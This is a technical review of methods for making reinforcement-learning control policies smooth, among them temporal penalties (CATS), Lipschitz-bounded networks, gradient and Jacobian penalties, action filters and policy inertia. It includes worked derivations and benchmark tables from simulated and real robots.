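Kwak and Hwang tested the idea without the Grad-CAPS penalty by fine-tuning finished SAC policies with a trained predictor. The smoothness score fell by an average of 15% across four tasks, with little change in return. With PPO, adding the new spatial term to the Grad-CAPS penalty lowered the score by a further 26% on the hopping robot and 36% on a two-legged walker. Return fell for the hopping robot and rose for the walker, but both changes were small compared with the spread of results. They warn that heavy noise enlarges the set of similar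 states and may weaken the method.

### CATS and a proof about shared next states

Ahn and colleagues removed the spatial term again in October 2026. They argue that this term penalises changes in action in every direction around a state, including directions in which a different action would earn more reward. The temporal term penalises changes only along the direction in which the system moves. Their method, Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness (CATS), uses the squared temporal term and raises its weight during training.

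Penalising changes in action over time provably also makes actions more similar across different states that lead to the same next state. This partly explains how the penalty could help with sensor noise, even though noise moves the observation in different directions from those it moves in over time.

Let μ(s) be the policy's mean action in state s. The temporal penalty L_T is the average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖² over pairs of a current state s and its next state s′. If these pairs are grouped by next state, L_S is the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² over current states u and v drawn independently from the same group. This L_S differs from the spatial term in CAPS. The claim is that L_S is at most 2·L_T.

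Within one group, the next state s′ is fixed, so the action c = μ(s′) is fixed too. Let m be the average of μ(u) over the current states u in the group.

1. Write μ(u) − c as (μ(u) − m) + (m − c) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because μ(u) − m does. The average of ‖μ(u) − c‖² is therefore V + ‖m − c‖², where V is the average of ‖μ(u) − m‖².
2. Write μ(u) − μ(v) as (μ(u) − m) − (μ(v) − m) and square it. The cross term again averages to zero, because u and v are independent. Each of the other two terms averages to V, so the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² is 2V.
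3. Since ‖m − c‖² cannot be negative, step 1 gives at least V, which is half the result of step 2. The group's temporal penalty is therefore at least half the average squared difference between its actions.
4. Averaging over all groups gives L_T ≥ L_S/2, or L_S ≤ 2·L_T.

For example, suppose two equally likely states lead to the same next state. The policy's actions are 0.2 and 0.6 in the two states and 0.5 in the next one. The temporal penalty is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. Two states drawn independently differ half the time, so the average squared difference between their actions is 0.16/2 = 0.08, below the bound of 0.10.

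### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not cover nearby states that have no next state in common. In a noiseless loop where each next state has only one possible predecessor, every group contains a single state. L_S is then zero for any policy, and the bound holds without restricting anything.

The controller a = e + 50z is a counterexample. If z is always zero in training, it has the same L_T and L_S as a = e, and both controllers satisfy the bound, but a = e + 50z is far more sensitive to noise in z. The bound also applies to an average, so it allows large differences between actions in rare states.

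Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not by itself imply spatial smoothness. They assume that nearby states often share some possible next states, and tested this in simulation. Exact matches are rare when states are continuous, so they grouped transitions whose next states were very close. In groups of four, the average squared difference between actions fell from 0.384 to 0.006 for PPO on the hopping robot, and from 0.535 to 0.038 on the walker.

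When noise was added directly to the observations, CATS policies were about as insensitive to it as policies from several methods with explicit spatial penalties, except with SAC on a lunar-landing task. On the pendulum and lunar-landing tasks, adding random noise to the next state inside the temporal penalty reduced the sensitivity further but also reduced the return. These results support the assumption for the simulated tasks, where training covers most of the directions that matter.

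A test on a real robot arm shows that a temporal penalty can also be enough outside simulation. The team trained PPO policies from camera images and joint readings, and gave each method 36 targets to reach. CATS held the arm within 10 centimetres of the target for one second in 72% of attempts, CAPS in 50% and ordinary PPO in 8%. CATS was as smooth on the real arm as in simulation, unlike the temporal-only policies on Mysore and colleagues' drone. However, the team tested only one policy per method on the arm. In ten attempts to place a cube, CAPS succeeded six times and CATS five.

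### Raising the weight during training

A strong penalty from the start can stop an agent from discovering actions that earn a high return. CATS therefore increases the penalty's weight linearly from 0 at the start of training to λ at the end.

Ahn and colleagues compared this schedule with two constant weights: λ, which matches its final value, and λ/2, which matches its average. The difference was largest for SAC on the ant task:

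| Weight of the temporal penalty | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Constant λ/2 | 3,129 | 0.53 |
| Constant λ | 2,572 | 0.29 |
| Rising from 0 to λ | 4,251 | 0.56 |

Both constant weights lowered the return, while the rising weight did not. It produced about the same smoothness as the constant λ/2, but almost twice the score of the constant λ. The rising weight had a higher average return than either constant weight in five of the six combinations of three tasks and two algorithms. The ant task with SAC was the only combination where its 95% confidence interval did not overlap with those of both alternatives.

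## What happens when the policy's sensitivity to its input is limited?

A penalty on changes in action smooths the policy only where training samples it. Designers can instead limit the policy's sensitivity to its input. If its Lipschitz constant is L, a change in the observation can move the action by at most L times the size of that change.

Limiting the policy's sensitivity to L limits how much both motion and noise can change the action. Suppose the system's motion changes the observation by at most 0.1 per step, and sensor noise shifts each observation by at most 0.02. Two consecutive noise errors can differ by up to 0.04, so the action can change by at most 0.14·L per step. That is 0.14 for the controller a = e and about 7 for a = e + 50z. A small L does not by itself make the loop stable, as we saw with the one-line controller, but grid engineers sometimes know enough about the system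 to derive a limit that does.

### Why the exact constant is too costly to compute

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is linear and its steepness is easy to calculate. The Lipschitz constant is the steepness of the steepest pattern that an observation can produce. Ten units allow up to 1,024 patterns, and 64 allow up to 18 billion billion. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* notes that calculating the constant exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every network.

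An upper bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant takes much less computation than the exact value. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. The usual activation functions, including ReLU, never have a slope above 1, so the product of the matrices' norms is an upper bound on the constant.

This bound can be far too high. Suppose the first layer of a network turns the readings (x, y) into (10x, 0.1y). After the ReLU units, the second layer multiplies the first signal by 0.1 and the second by 10. For positive readings the output is (x, y), and the exact constant is 1. But each layer has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100. The bound is too high because the second layer shrinks the signal that the first layer stretches. If a second copy of this network is stacked on top, the bound rises to 10,000, but the exact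 constant is still 1.

### Bounds built into the network

Spectral normalisation divides each layer's matrix by its norm, so that every layer has a norm of 1. A single scaling factor then sets the overall limit. The policy is guaranteed to stay within this limit, but it may be much less sensitive to its input than the limit requires. Normalising the two-layer example turns its output into (0.01x, 0.01y), which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.01 although the limit allows 1.

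Sandwich layers avoid much of this loss by bounding two matrices and the activation between them together. Each layer computes

g(x) = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b)

Here σ is the activation function, b is a set of offsets, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. The matrices A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The layer divides each hidden signal by an entry of Ψ before the activation and multiplies it by the same entry afterwards, so the two scalings can offset each other. The two-layer example is a layer of this kind, with A and B both equal to I/√2 and Ψ containing 0.1 and 10. In a Sandwich layer, both norms can therefore be 10 while the constant is still guaranteed to be at most 1.

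The same paper compared these layers on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The team trained four networks of each kind and searched for the steepest slope that each one actually had:

| Network | Guaranteed limit | Steepest slope found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.1 | −18.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 |
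| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.2 | 17.5 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 |

A policy did not need to be steep to play well. A Sandwich network with a slope of about 4 won easily, while a spectrally normalised one with a slope of about 6 lost almost every point. The team concludes that spectral normalisation leaves too few good policies for training to find. Training was also very slow even at the loosest limits, which probably lowered the scores further. To make a Sandwich network with a limit of 10 lose, an attacker had to alter the images more than ten times as much as for an ordinary network.

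The pendulum experiment compared only Sandwich and ordinary networks. When readings arrived a tenth of a second late, the ordinary policy could not hold the pendulum upright, but a Sandwich policy with a sensitivity limit of 4 could. Tightening the limit to 3 made performance worse.

### Why spectral normalisation worked on a humanoid robot

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) had more success with spectral normalisation in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. Their policies walked in simulation and on a real humanoid, and training needed less memory than with a penalty on the policy's gradient.

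The two results are compatible because the same numerical limit can be strict on one task and loose on another, depending on the units of the observations and actions. A robot's motors can amplify a small command, but a Pong policy has to turn a change in a few pixels into a strong preference for one paddle movement, which is difficult with a tight limit.

The tasks also differ in how much they benefit from smooth control. Abrupt commands that work in simulation can fail on real motors, so a gentler policy helps a walking robot, whereas a Pong paddle can shake without penalty. Finally, Shin and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with a gradient penalty, which doesn't address whether Sandwich layers make better use of the same limit.

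### Penalising the gradient

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) proposed a gradient penalty called LCP in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*. It adds the average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² to the training loss, where π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. This penalises the policy if a small change in the state would make the chosen action much more or less likely.

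For a Gaussian policy with mean μ, Jacobian J and a fixed standard deviation σ, the gradient is Jᵀ(a − μ)/σ². Averaging its squared size over the random actions gives

(sum of the squared entries of J) / σ²

With σ = 0.1, this is 100 for a = e and 250,100 for a = e + 50z. The large coefficient of z raises the penalty even if z never changes in training, because the software calculates the slope in every direction. If training can adjust σ, it can reduce the penalty by making the policy's actions more random, without making the mean action any smoother.

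LCP starts from a strict limit on the gradient in every state, but finding the steepest state is impractical. The team therefore replaced the maximum with an average over visited states, and the strict limit with a penalty of fixed weight. This encourages a gentle policy but guarantees nothing. In simulated humanoid walking, three training runs per method gave these averages:

| Method | Action jitter | Energy use | Task return |
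|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Filter on the actions | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness terms in the reward | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| LCP | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |

LCP removed 92% of the jitter and reduced the return by about 10%. Halving the penalty's weight raised the jitter only to 3.7, so the result did not depend on precise tuning. The policies also worked on several real humanoids, and *DAMP* (2026) still uses the penalty for humanoid walking.

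However, a slope measured at single points can be misleading. The two-valued controller has a slope of zero at every error except zero, where its output jumps from −1 to +1. If no recorded state falls exactly on the jump, the gradient penalty is zero.

### Comparing states that lie a short distance apart

A penalty can detect such jumps by comparing the policy's outputs at two points. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) picks the second point by shifting each reading from its current value by a random amount, up to the size of its change during the step. If the error falls from 1 to 0.9, for example, the second point lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This range is wider when the system moves faster.

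L2C2, short for locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, then measures how much the policy's action distribution differs between the two points and divides by their relative distance. Like LCP, it replaces the maximum with an average and the constraint with a penalty, so it encourages the limit without enforcing it. L2C2 does not vary a reading that stays the same during a step, so if z is always zero, a = e + 50z gets the same penalty as a = e. Kobayashi's simulations avoided this problem by adding noise to every reading.

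In tests on four simulated tasks, L2C2 reduced the average change in action by 11% to 27% on three and increased it by 11% on the fourth, a hopping robot. Average returns rose on all four. CAPS, the earlier penalty on differences between nearby states, produced almost constant actions and low returns on most tasks, but Kobayashi used its published default weights without tuning them.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, later found that the original L2C2 hardly smoothed policies at all. They identified three causes:

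- The method gives close neighbours more weight, but it measures distance by the reading that moved most. With n readings, the largest of n random fractions averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three readings and 0.98 for fifty. In large systems, nearly every neighbour therefore counts as distant and gets a low weight.
- The measure of difference between two action distributions cannot exceed 1. Where the policy changes most sharply, the measure is already near its maximum, so a small improvement barely reduces the penalty.
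- An average gives the few steepest places little influence.

Their new version corrects the distance formula, uses an unbounded measure of difference, and gives the largest violations more weight. It produced smoother actions in all six combinations of three tasks and two algorithms, and performance fell in only one. LCP was less reliable and added jitter in one combination. The team attributes this to a gradient covering only a tiny neighbourhood, smaller than the sensor noise. They also used a much lower weight for LCP than its inventors did, so LCP was not tested at its best.

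In ten trials on a real four-legged robot, the new version also lowered joint speeds, torques and energy use, while tracking errors stayed about the same as without smoothing. When the sideways speed command was doubled and the pauses between commands were removed, the robot fell over with the ordinary policy but not with the smoothed one.

### Penalising the whole Jacobian

The gradient that LCP penalises contains the factor a − μ, so the penalty for each sampled action covers only one combination of the Jacobian's rows. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) instead penalises the sum of all the Jacobian's squared entries. With an ordinary network, each training iteration then took about 1.5 times as long, and training needed almost twice as many iterations.

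They avoided this cost by changing the network. Their simulated character imitates a recorded movement, and the network sees only the target pose from the recording. It outputs a matrix K and an offset k, and the action is

a = K·s + k + â

where s is the character's actual state and â contains the recorded joint angles. The Jacobian is simply K, so the software can read it off without further calculation. For a fixed recording, the policy is a sequence of linear controllers, one for each moment. This also makes the exact Lipschitz constant easy to compute, because at each moment it is the norm of K. Training still only encourages K to be small, but an engineer can check the result before using it.

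The table shows the percentage of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, which the team considers unnatural for a human body:

| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| LCP | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, linear policy | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Strong reward penalty on action changes | 1.5 | failed to learn | 0.5 |

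LCP probably did poorly because its penalty was too weak. The team gave both penalties a weight of 10, but their version of LCP averages σ² times the sum of the squared Jacobian entries. They set σ² to 0.01, so this penalty was only about a hundredth as strong as the Jacobian penalty. The original LCP also divides by σ⁴, which would have made the penalty far stronger.

The Jacobian penalty worked with the same weight on all three movements, while the strong reward penalty prevented the character from learning the backflip. But the Jacobian penalty does not limit how fast K, k and â change over time. Xie and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the weaker result on the backflip, in which the state also changes quickly. The linear policy needs a movement to imitate, so it does not suit every task. It did work on a real four-legged robot with an arm, using matrices calculated in advance.

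### Different limits in different directions

A single limit on sensitivity applies equally in every direction, but a humanoid may need to hold its height firmly while its hand yields to a push. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) derived a separate limit for each direction from the stiffness the task requires.

Their policy sets target joint angles, and a conventional controller applies a torque proportional to the gap between the target and the actual angle. If the conventional controller has stiffness P, the policy has slope J, and the software multiplies the policy's output by α before using it, the joint's effective stiffness is

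P·(1 − α·J)

Suppose P is 100 newton-metres per radian and α is 0.25. With a slope of 0, the joint has the controller's own stiffness of 100. With a slope of 2, the target moves half as far as the joint when something pushes the joint, in the same direction, and the stiffness falls to 50. With a slope of −2, the stiffness rises to 150. A strict limit on the size of the slope therefore only brings the stiffness closer to 100, since the policy has to react to the push to make the joint softer than its controller.

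He and Nakamura therefore limit the stiffness itself. They convert the maximum stiffness they want in each direction into a limit for the joints and penalise any excess. The penalty does not guarantee that the stiffness stays within the limit. When they hung a constant load of 40 newtons from a simulated hand, the measured stiffness was about 1,000 newtons per metre when the limit was 1,000, but about 400 when the limit was 200.

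In simulated walking, the three versions of the method lowered action jitter by 23% to 27% and average energy use by 34% to 37%, compared with no limit on sensitivity. Jitter in the joints' speeds rose, however, even though the commands were smoother. When a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to the real robot's hand was dropped, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the method and 2.4 seconds without it.

### Networks that rescale or filter

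In *LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023), the network divides its output by the norm of its Jacobian at the current observation, then multiplies the result by a learned number K. This is meant to give the network a local slope of about K. K can vary with the observation, and training penalises large values of K.

For a ReLU network with constant K, the limit on sensitivity holds within each linear piece, but the policy's output can still jump at the boundaries between pieces. Suppose the original output is x when x is below 1 and 2x − 1 when x is above 1. Dividing each piece by its slope gives x below the boundary and x − 0.5 above it. The slope is now 1 on both sides, but the output drops from 1 to 0.5 at x = 1.

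The network also has to calculate its Jacobian at every step after training, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider poorly suited to small onboard computers. Kwak and Hwang point out that penalties add computation only during training.

*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses sensor noise and the policy's steepness separately. The first layer splits recent observations into frequencies, multiplies each by a learned factor, and recombines them, so the network can suppress frequencies that contain mostly noise. A penalty on the Jacobian of the rest of the network encourages a low Lipschitz constant but doesn't guarantee one. The team reports less noise sensitivity and smoother actions than earlier methods, in simulation and on real machines.

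Averaging the last five readings cuts independent noise by more than half, but the added delay lowers the one-line controller's largest stable gain from 2 to about 0.95. A learned filter can balance noise against delay better for a particular task, but it still needs old readings to identify noise.

Neither network removed all the chatter that came from the critic. When *POISE* added its critic penalty during training, the smoothness score fell further, by a factor of 1.2 to 4.3 for LipsNet and 1.1 to 13 for LipsNet++. The return rose on the lunar-landing task but fell for the hopping robot and the walker.

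Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, put the filter inside the network's units. Each unit in their network, SmODE, has a memory x that follows the differential equation

dx/dt = f·(g − x)

The unit moves towards a target g at a speed set by f, and the network learns how both depend on its inputs. If the unit's state x is −1 and the target jumps to 1, one step of the numerical solver moves x to −0.82 when f is 0.1, and to 0.82 when f is 10. The network can therefore respond slowly in some situations and quickly in others.

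If g and x both stay between −M and M, x cannot change faster than 2·f·M. The team proves a bound of this kind, which limits how fast the action changes over time, and adds penalties that keep f and the targets small. The bound holds for any trained network, but training determines how tight it is.

In a simulated lane change with the most sensor noise, the average change in action was 0.96 with an ordinary network, 0.22 with LipsNet and 0.18 with SmODE. SmODE also earned the highest return. An earlier differential-equation network reduced the average change only to 0.78, so memory alone does not explain the improvement. SmODE also had the smoothest actions on eight other tasks, though often by a smaller margin. Training SmODE takes two to three times as long as training an ordinary network.

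### When a task needs an abrupt response

The main objection to all these limits is that some tasks need a steep policy. For example, a policy with a constant below 0.5 cannot correct the balanced pole's tilt strongly enough to keep it up. He and Nakamura found a similar threshold on their humanoid, where a single limit of 2 was close to the lowest that worked and anything much lower made the robot unstable.

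One option is to vary the limit across inputs. A cart that has to reach its goal quickly must switch abruptly from accelerating to braking halfway there, but its policy can be less sensitive near the goal. LipsNet allows this by letting the Lipschitz constant K depend on the observation. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* uses a second network to set the local limit, so that a walking robot can balance performance against robustness. L2C2 penalizes sharp changes in action instead of setting explicit local limits, so the rest of the training loss can outweigh the penalty where a sharp change is valuable.

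However, a local limit gives less protection, because noise still has a large effect wherever the policy is steep. This does little harm if the system passes through the steep region quickly, as the cart does halfway along its track, but if the system stays there, noise can keep flipping the action. This difference doesn't appear in a noiseless simulator, so the agent needs realistic noise during training to learn where a steep response does more good than harm.

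## Which smoothing methods work best, and what do they cost?

Penalties and sensitivity limits change the policy itself. Engineers can also smooth the policy's actions before they reach the machine. This needs no retraining, but it usually makes the machine respond later.

### Filters add delay

A low-pass filter lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), in which a skid-steer loader learned stunts such as rearing up and balancing, gives a simple version:

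applied action = β × (previous applied action) + (1 − β) × (policy's new action)

The filter does nothing when β = 0 and smooths heavily when β is near 1. One of the paper's controllers worked on the real loader without the filter but behaved better with it.

| β | What remains of an action alternating between +1 and −1 | Delay behind a steadily changing action | Steps to complete 90% of a sudden change |
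|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.33 | 1 step | 4 |
| 0.8 | ±0.11 | 4 steps | 11 |
| 0.9 | ±0.05 | 9 steps | 22 |

If a policy that acts ten times a second suddenly commands full braking, smoothing with β = 0.8 makes the car brake at 20% of full strength at first and reach 90% about a second later.

This delay also affects the closed loop. The one-line controller with k = 1 removes an error of 1 in a single step. With the β = 0.8 filter, the error instead goes 1, 0.8, 0.48, 0.13, −0.18, −0.39, −0.48 before it turns back. The system overshoots by almost half the original error, and the swings shrink by only 11% per step. But the applied action is much smoother, because it never changes by more than 0.2 in one step, compared with 1 without the filter.

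A moving average, which applies the mean of the last w actions, lags by (w − 1)/2 steps. Shamass (2026), in *ZAPS-DA*, worked out that a moving average must lag by 0.84 seconds to cut a simulated car's steering jitter about 15-fold. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 23 metres in that time.

### Why filters can fail with neural networks

In the filter test described earlier, two filters made a trained network oscillate slightly and a third made it lose control. Mysore and colleagues had tuned all three so that a classical PID controller settled quickly without overshooting. They suggest that the network had learned how the system responds without a filter, and overcompensated when a filter changed that response.

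Part of the explanation may be simpler, since the one-line controller also overshoots even though it has learned nothing about the system. The team also tuned the filters for a different controller. The test is good evidence against adding a filter without rechecking the closed loop, but not against all filters.

The obvious answer, training the policy with the filter in place, breaks the Markov assumption that reinforcement learning normally relies on. Under this assumption, the observation and the action together determine how likely each next state is, but with a filter, the applied action also depends on earlier ones. With β = 0.8, a new action of 1 is applied as 1 if the previous applied action was 1, but as 0.2 if it was 0. An agent that cannot observe the previous applied action therefore sees the same choice lead to different results.

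When Mysore and colleagues trained with filters but without a history of states, preliminary runs failed to learn. Adding the history worked on some simple tasks but not on their drone, which they think is probably because the drone's dynamics are more complex. The exponential filter needs a history of only one extra number per action, the last applied value, while a moving average over 18 actions needs 17.

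Other teams have trained successfully with filters. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a low-pass filter in training as critical for protecting a laboratory cart and pole from damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) used one with a 4 Hz cut-off on a two-legged robot. A jumping policy trained without it still jumped, but it jittered and earned a lower return. The robot still needed smoothness rewards with the filter, because its body can oscillate even when its commands are smooth. Making those rewards too large could teach the robot to stand still.

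### Rate limits and dead bands

A rate limit caps how far the action can move in one step. With a cap of 0.1, an action alternating between +1 and −1 shrinks to a ripple of ±0.05, while any action that changes more slowly than the cap passes through without delay. Larger jumps are delayed more, and going from full throttle (+1) to full brake (−1) takes 20 steps. The same cap makes the one-line controller with k = 1 overshoot by 0.6 when it corrects an error of 1.

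*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) builds a limit into the policy so that an aircraft's control surface moves by at most 0.01 degrees per step. One version still kept switching the pitch rate it requested from a lower-level controller. Applying a low-pass filter to that request smoothed both the request and the control surface's movement.

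A dead band holds the last action until the new one differs from it by more than a set amount. This removes small jitter completely but leaves large swings unchanged. It can also create a limit cycle. Suppose the band is 0.1, the error is zero and the last action was 0.08. The one-line controller with k = 1 now outputs zero, but the change is too small to pass, so the dead band repeats 0.08 and the error becomes −0.08. The controller then outputs −0.08, which passes and returns the error to zero. Its next output is zero, but the dead band repeats −0.08 and the error becomes 0.08. The error keeps cycling through 0, −0.08, 0 and 0.08.

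### Keeping the previous action

When an agent chooses from a list, averaging two actions may be meaningless, since there is no action halfway between turning left and accelerating. A simple alternative is to keep the previous action unless another has a clearly higher estimated value. In the earlier Pong example, where moving up was worth 5.00 and moving down 5.01, a margin of 0.05 would stop the paddle from shaking. If the estimates are correct, each step loses at most 0.05 in value. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) recommends such margins, along with short commitments to a chosen plan, for robots that keep switching between two equally good routes, though the examples are route planners on a grid rather than trained policies.

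Chen and colleagues use a method they call policy inertia. They train a second network to output a probability μ from the current state and the last action. The agent repeats its last action with probability μ and otherwise follows the original policy.

If the original policy picks one of two equally good actions at random, the agent switches actions on half of all steps, but on only a tenth with μ = 0.8. If μ stayed at 0.8 when a change was urgent, the agent would wait four extra steps on average, and 11% of the time it would still not have switched after ten steps. The second network therefore has to lower μ when a change matters. In one simulated overtaking manoeuvre, it blocked an unnecessary move to the right and later lowered μ to allow a necessary move to the left.

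Chen and colleagues prove that, for any policy, some choice of μ neither increases switching nor lowers return. This guarantee is weak because μ = 0 meets both conditions by leaving the policy unchanged. The experiments are better evidence. On four driving tasks and four Atari games, with five training runs each, agents with policy inertia switched less often than ordinary DQN and SAC agents and earned similar returns. When the team forced μ to stay above a high minimum, switching fell further, but performance also fell.

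They also tested action repetition, where the agent chooses both an action and whether to hold it for 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps. On two driving tasks, this reduced switching but received less reward than policy inertia after the same amount of training. They attribute the lower reward to the agent having fewer decisions to learn from. An agent that commits to an action for eight steps also cannot react until those steps are over.

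### The 2024 benchmark

Christmann and colleagues compared seven methods that change the policy, using PPO on eight tasks with nine training runs each. Two were their own hybrids of LipsNet, the network that rescales its output by its own steepness, and a penalty from either CAPS or L2C2. The table shows three of the tasks: the four-legged ant, a lunar lander, and a robot hand that turns a cube. Lower scores mean smoother control.

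| Method | Ant: return | Ant: score | Lander: return | Lander: score | Hand: return | Hand: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 833 | 1.94 | 170 | 0.62 | 5,025 | 1.82 |
| CAPS | 1,027 | 1.11 | −117 | 0.22 | 4,421 | 1.63 |
| L2C2 | 791 | 1.49 | 192 | 0.54 | 5,190 | 1.64 |
| Spectral normalisation, last layer | 1,108 | 0.70 | −126 | 0.39 | 166 | 0.09 |
| Learned limit for each layer | 137 | 1.07 | 92 | 0.62 | 1,213 | 1.28 |
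| LipsNet | 959 | 1.38 | 114 | 0.55 | 4,784 | 1.77 |
| LipsNet + CAPS | 1,683 | 0.75 | −304 | 0.06 | 3,923 | 1.58 |
| LipsNet + L2C2 | 1,684 | 0.87 | −281 | 0.10 | 4,913 | 1.57 |

Christmann and colleagues recommend L2C2 and its hybrid with LipsNet. They report that the hybrid made control 26.8% smoother on average and made the return at most 2.8% worse. Those figures exclude the ant and lander tasks, where results varied widely between methods. On the lander, both hybrids produced the smoothest actions but very low returns. The team suspects that these policies got stuck optimising smoothness before they had learned to land. But the hybrid's average return was also 3.6% worse on one of the six remaining tasks, in which an arm reaches for a target.

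The team also ran every method on a real four-legged robot. L2C2 and the hybrid again did best, with smoother actions than ordinary PPO and similar returns. But on two of the three tasks, several other methods were less smooth than ordinary PPO. The team had trained all these policies with random variations in mass, friction and sensor noise, which already made them much smoother and left the other methods less to improve.

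### The October 2026 comparison

The comparison by Ahn and colleagues is more recent and covers PPO and SAC, with ten training runs for each method on five tasks. It includes their own method, CATS, which penalises changes in action over time and raises the penalty during training. The table compares CATS with ASAP, an earlier method from the same laboratory that was often second for smoothness.

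| Task | No smoothing: return | Score | ASAP: return | Score | CATS: return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1,411 | 1.464 | 2,807 | 1.111 | 2,973 | 0.127 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 | 1.162 | 2,780 | 0.441 | 3,002 | 0.222 |
| Lander, PPO | 221 | 0.209 | 191 | 0.213 | 227 | 0.194 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −218 | 0.469 | −223 | 0.449 | −184 | 0.343 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 | 1.682 | 3,754 | 0.490 | 4,071 | 0.407 |
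| Ant, SAC | 3,656 | 2.286 | 3,588 | 1.383 | 4,251 | 0.557 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 | 1.507 | 3,014 | 0.655 | 3,046 | 0.259 |
| Lander, SAC | 276 | 0.424 | 276 | 0.248 | 278 | 0.196 |
| Pendulum, SAC | −149 | 0.984 | −148 | 0.485 | −149 | 0.291 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 | 1.268 | 4,466 | 0.795 | 4,714 | 0.419 |

CATS cut the smoothness score by 63% on average and was the smoothest of the six methods in nine of the ten rows. Its average return never fell below that of the unsmoothed policy. The gains in smoothness are much more certain than the gains in return. On the ant with SAC, for example, the 95% confidence intervals for return overlap (3,656 ± 675 without smoothing and 4,251 ± 471 with CATS), while those for the smoothness score are far apart.

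Every other method lowered return on at least one task. With PPO, LipsNet++ lowered return from −218 to −671 on the pendulum and from 3,510 to 2,344 on the walker. CAPS lowered the hopper's return from 2,658 to 2,440, and L2C2 lowered the ant's from 3,656 to 2,927 with SAC while barely changing its smoothness. Many of the smaller losses are within the variation between training runs.

### With noisy sensors and on a real arm

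Ahn and colleagues then added random errors to the observations of the hopper and the walker. The table shows the results for the hopper with SAC. Noise is the largest possible error, expressed as a share of each reading's usual spread.

| Noise | No smoothing: return | Score | ASAP: return | Score | CATS: return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,656 | 1.507 | 3,014 | 0.655 | 3,046 | 0.259 |
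| 0.2 | 2,176 | 2.479 | 2,427 | 1.401 | 2,811 | 0.934 |
| 0.5 | 1,114 | 2.501 | 1,427 | 1.843 | 1,846 | 1.429 |

CATS stayed ahead as noise increased, but its advantage shrank. Its score was 83% lower than the unsmoothed policy's without noise and 43% lower at the highest noise level. A test in a noiseless simulator can therefore greatly overstate how much a method will smooth a deployed policy.

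CATS was smoother than the unsmoothed policy and had a higher return at every noise level, for both robots and both algorithms. But on the walker with PPO, CAPS was smoother than CATS at noise levels of 0.3 and above. At the highest level, CAPS scored 0.96 and CATS 1.12 (lower is smoother), with almost the same return. CAPS also penalises sensitivity to random changes in the observation, which may explain why it did well under noise.

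On the real robot arm, CATS reached the most targets to within 10 centimetres, but every method did poorly when the limit was 5 centimetres. CATS met the stricter limit for 6 of the 36 targets, ordinary PPO for 1 and CAPS for none. In simulation, CATS had met it every time and ordinary PPO 88% of the time. Smoothing made the real arm much steadier but did not recover most of the precision lost between simulation and the real arm. CAPS was slightly smoother than CATS on the real arm (0.081 against 0.105, where lower is smoother) but less accurate.

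### How far to trust the ranking

Ahn and colleagues chose the settings for their comparison in a way that favours CATS. They tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves, with the same budget. For each, they picked the smoothest setting whose average return stayed above the lower end of the unsmoothed policy's confidence interval. This rule makes a large loss of return unlikely. For CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP, they used settings that Kwak and Hwang had collected for earlier experiments, so these methods might have done better with the same tuning.

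The results of CAPS can depend heavily on its settings. In Shamass's driving-simulator experiments, SAC training broke down with the published CAPS weight. The penalty made the policy less random, so SAC automatically raised its bonus for random choices, and the bonus grew without limit. CAPS worked only after Shamass cut the weight about a hundredfold. With a retuned weight and a fixed bonus, it reduced steering jitter to about a third. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, CAPS reduced the ant's smoothness score by only 1% with SAC, which may partly reflect unsuitable settings.

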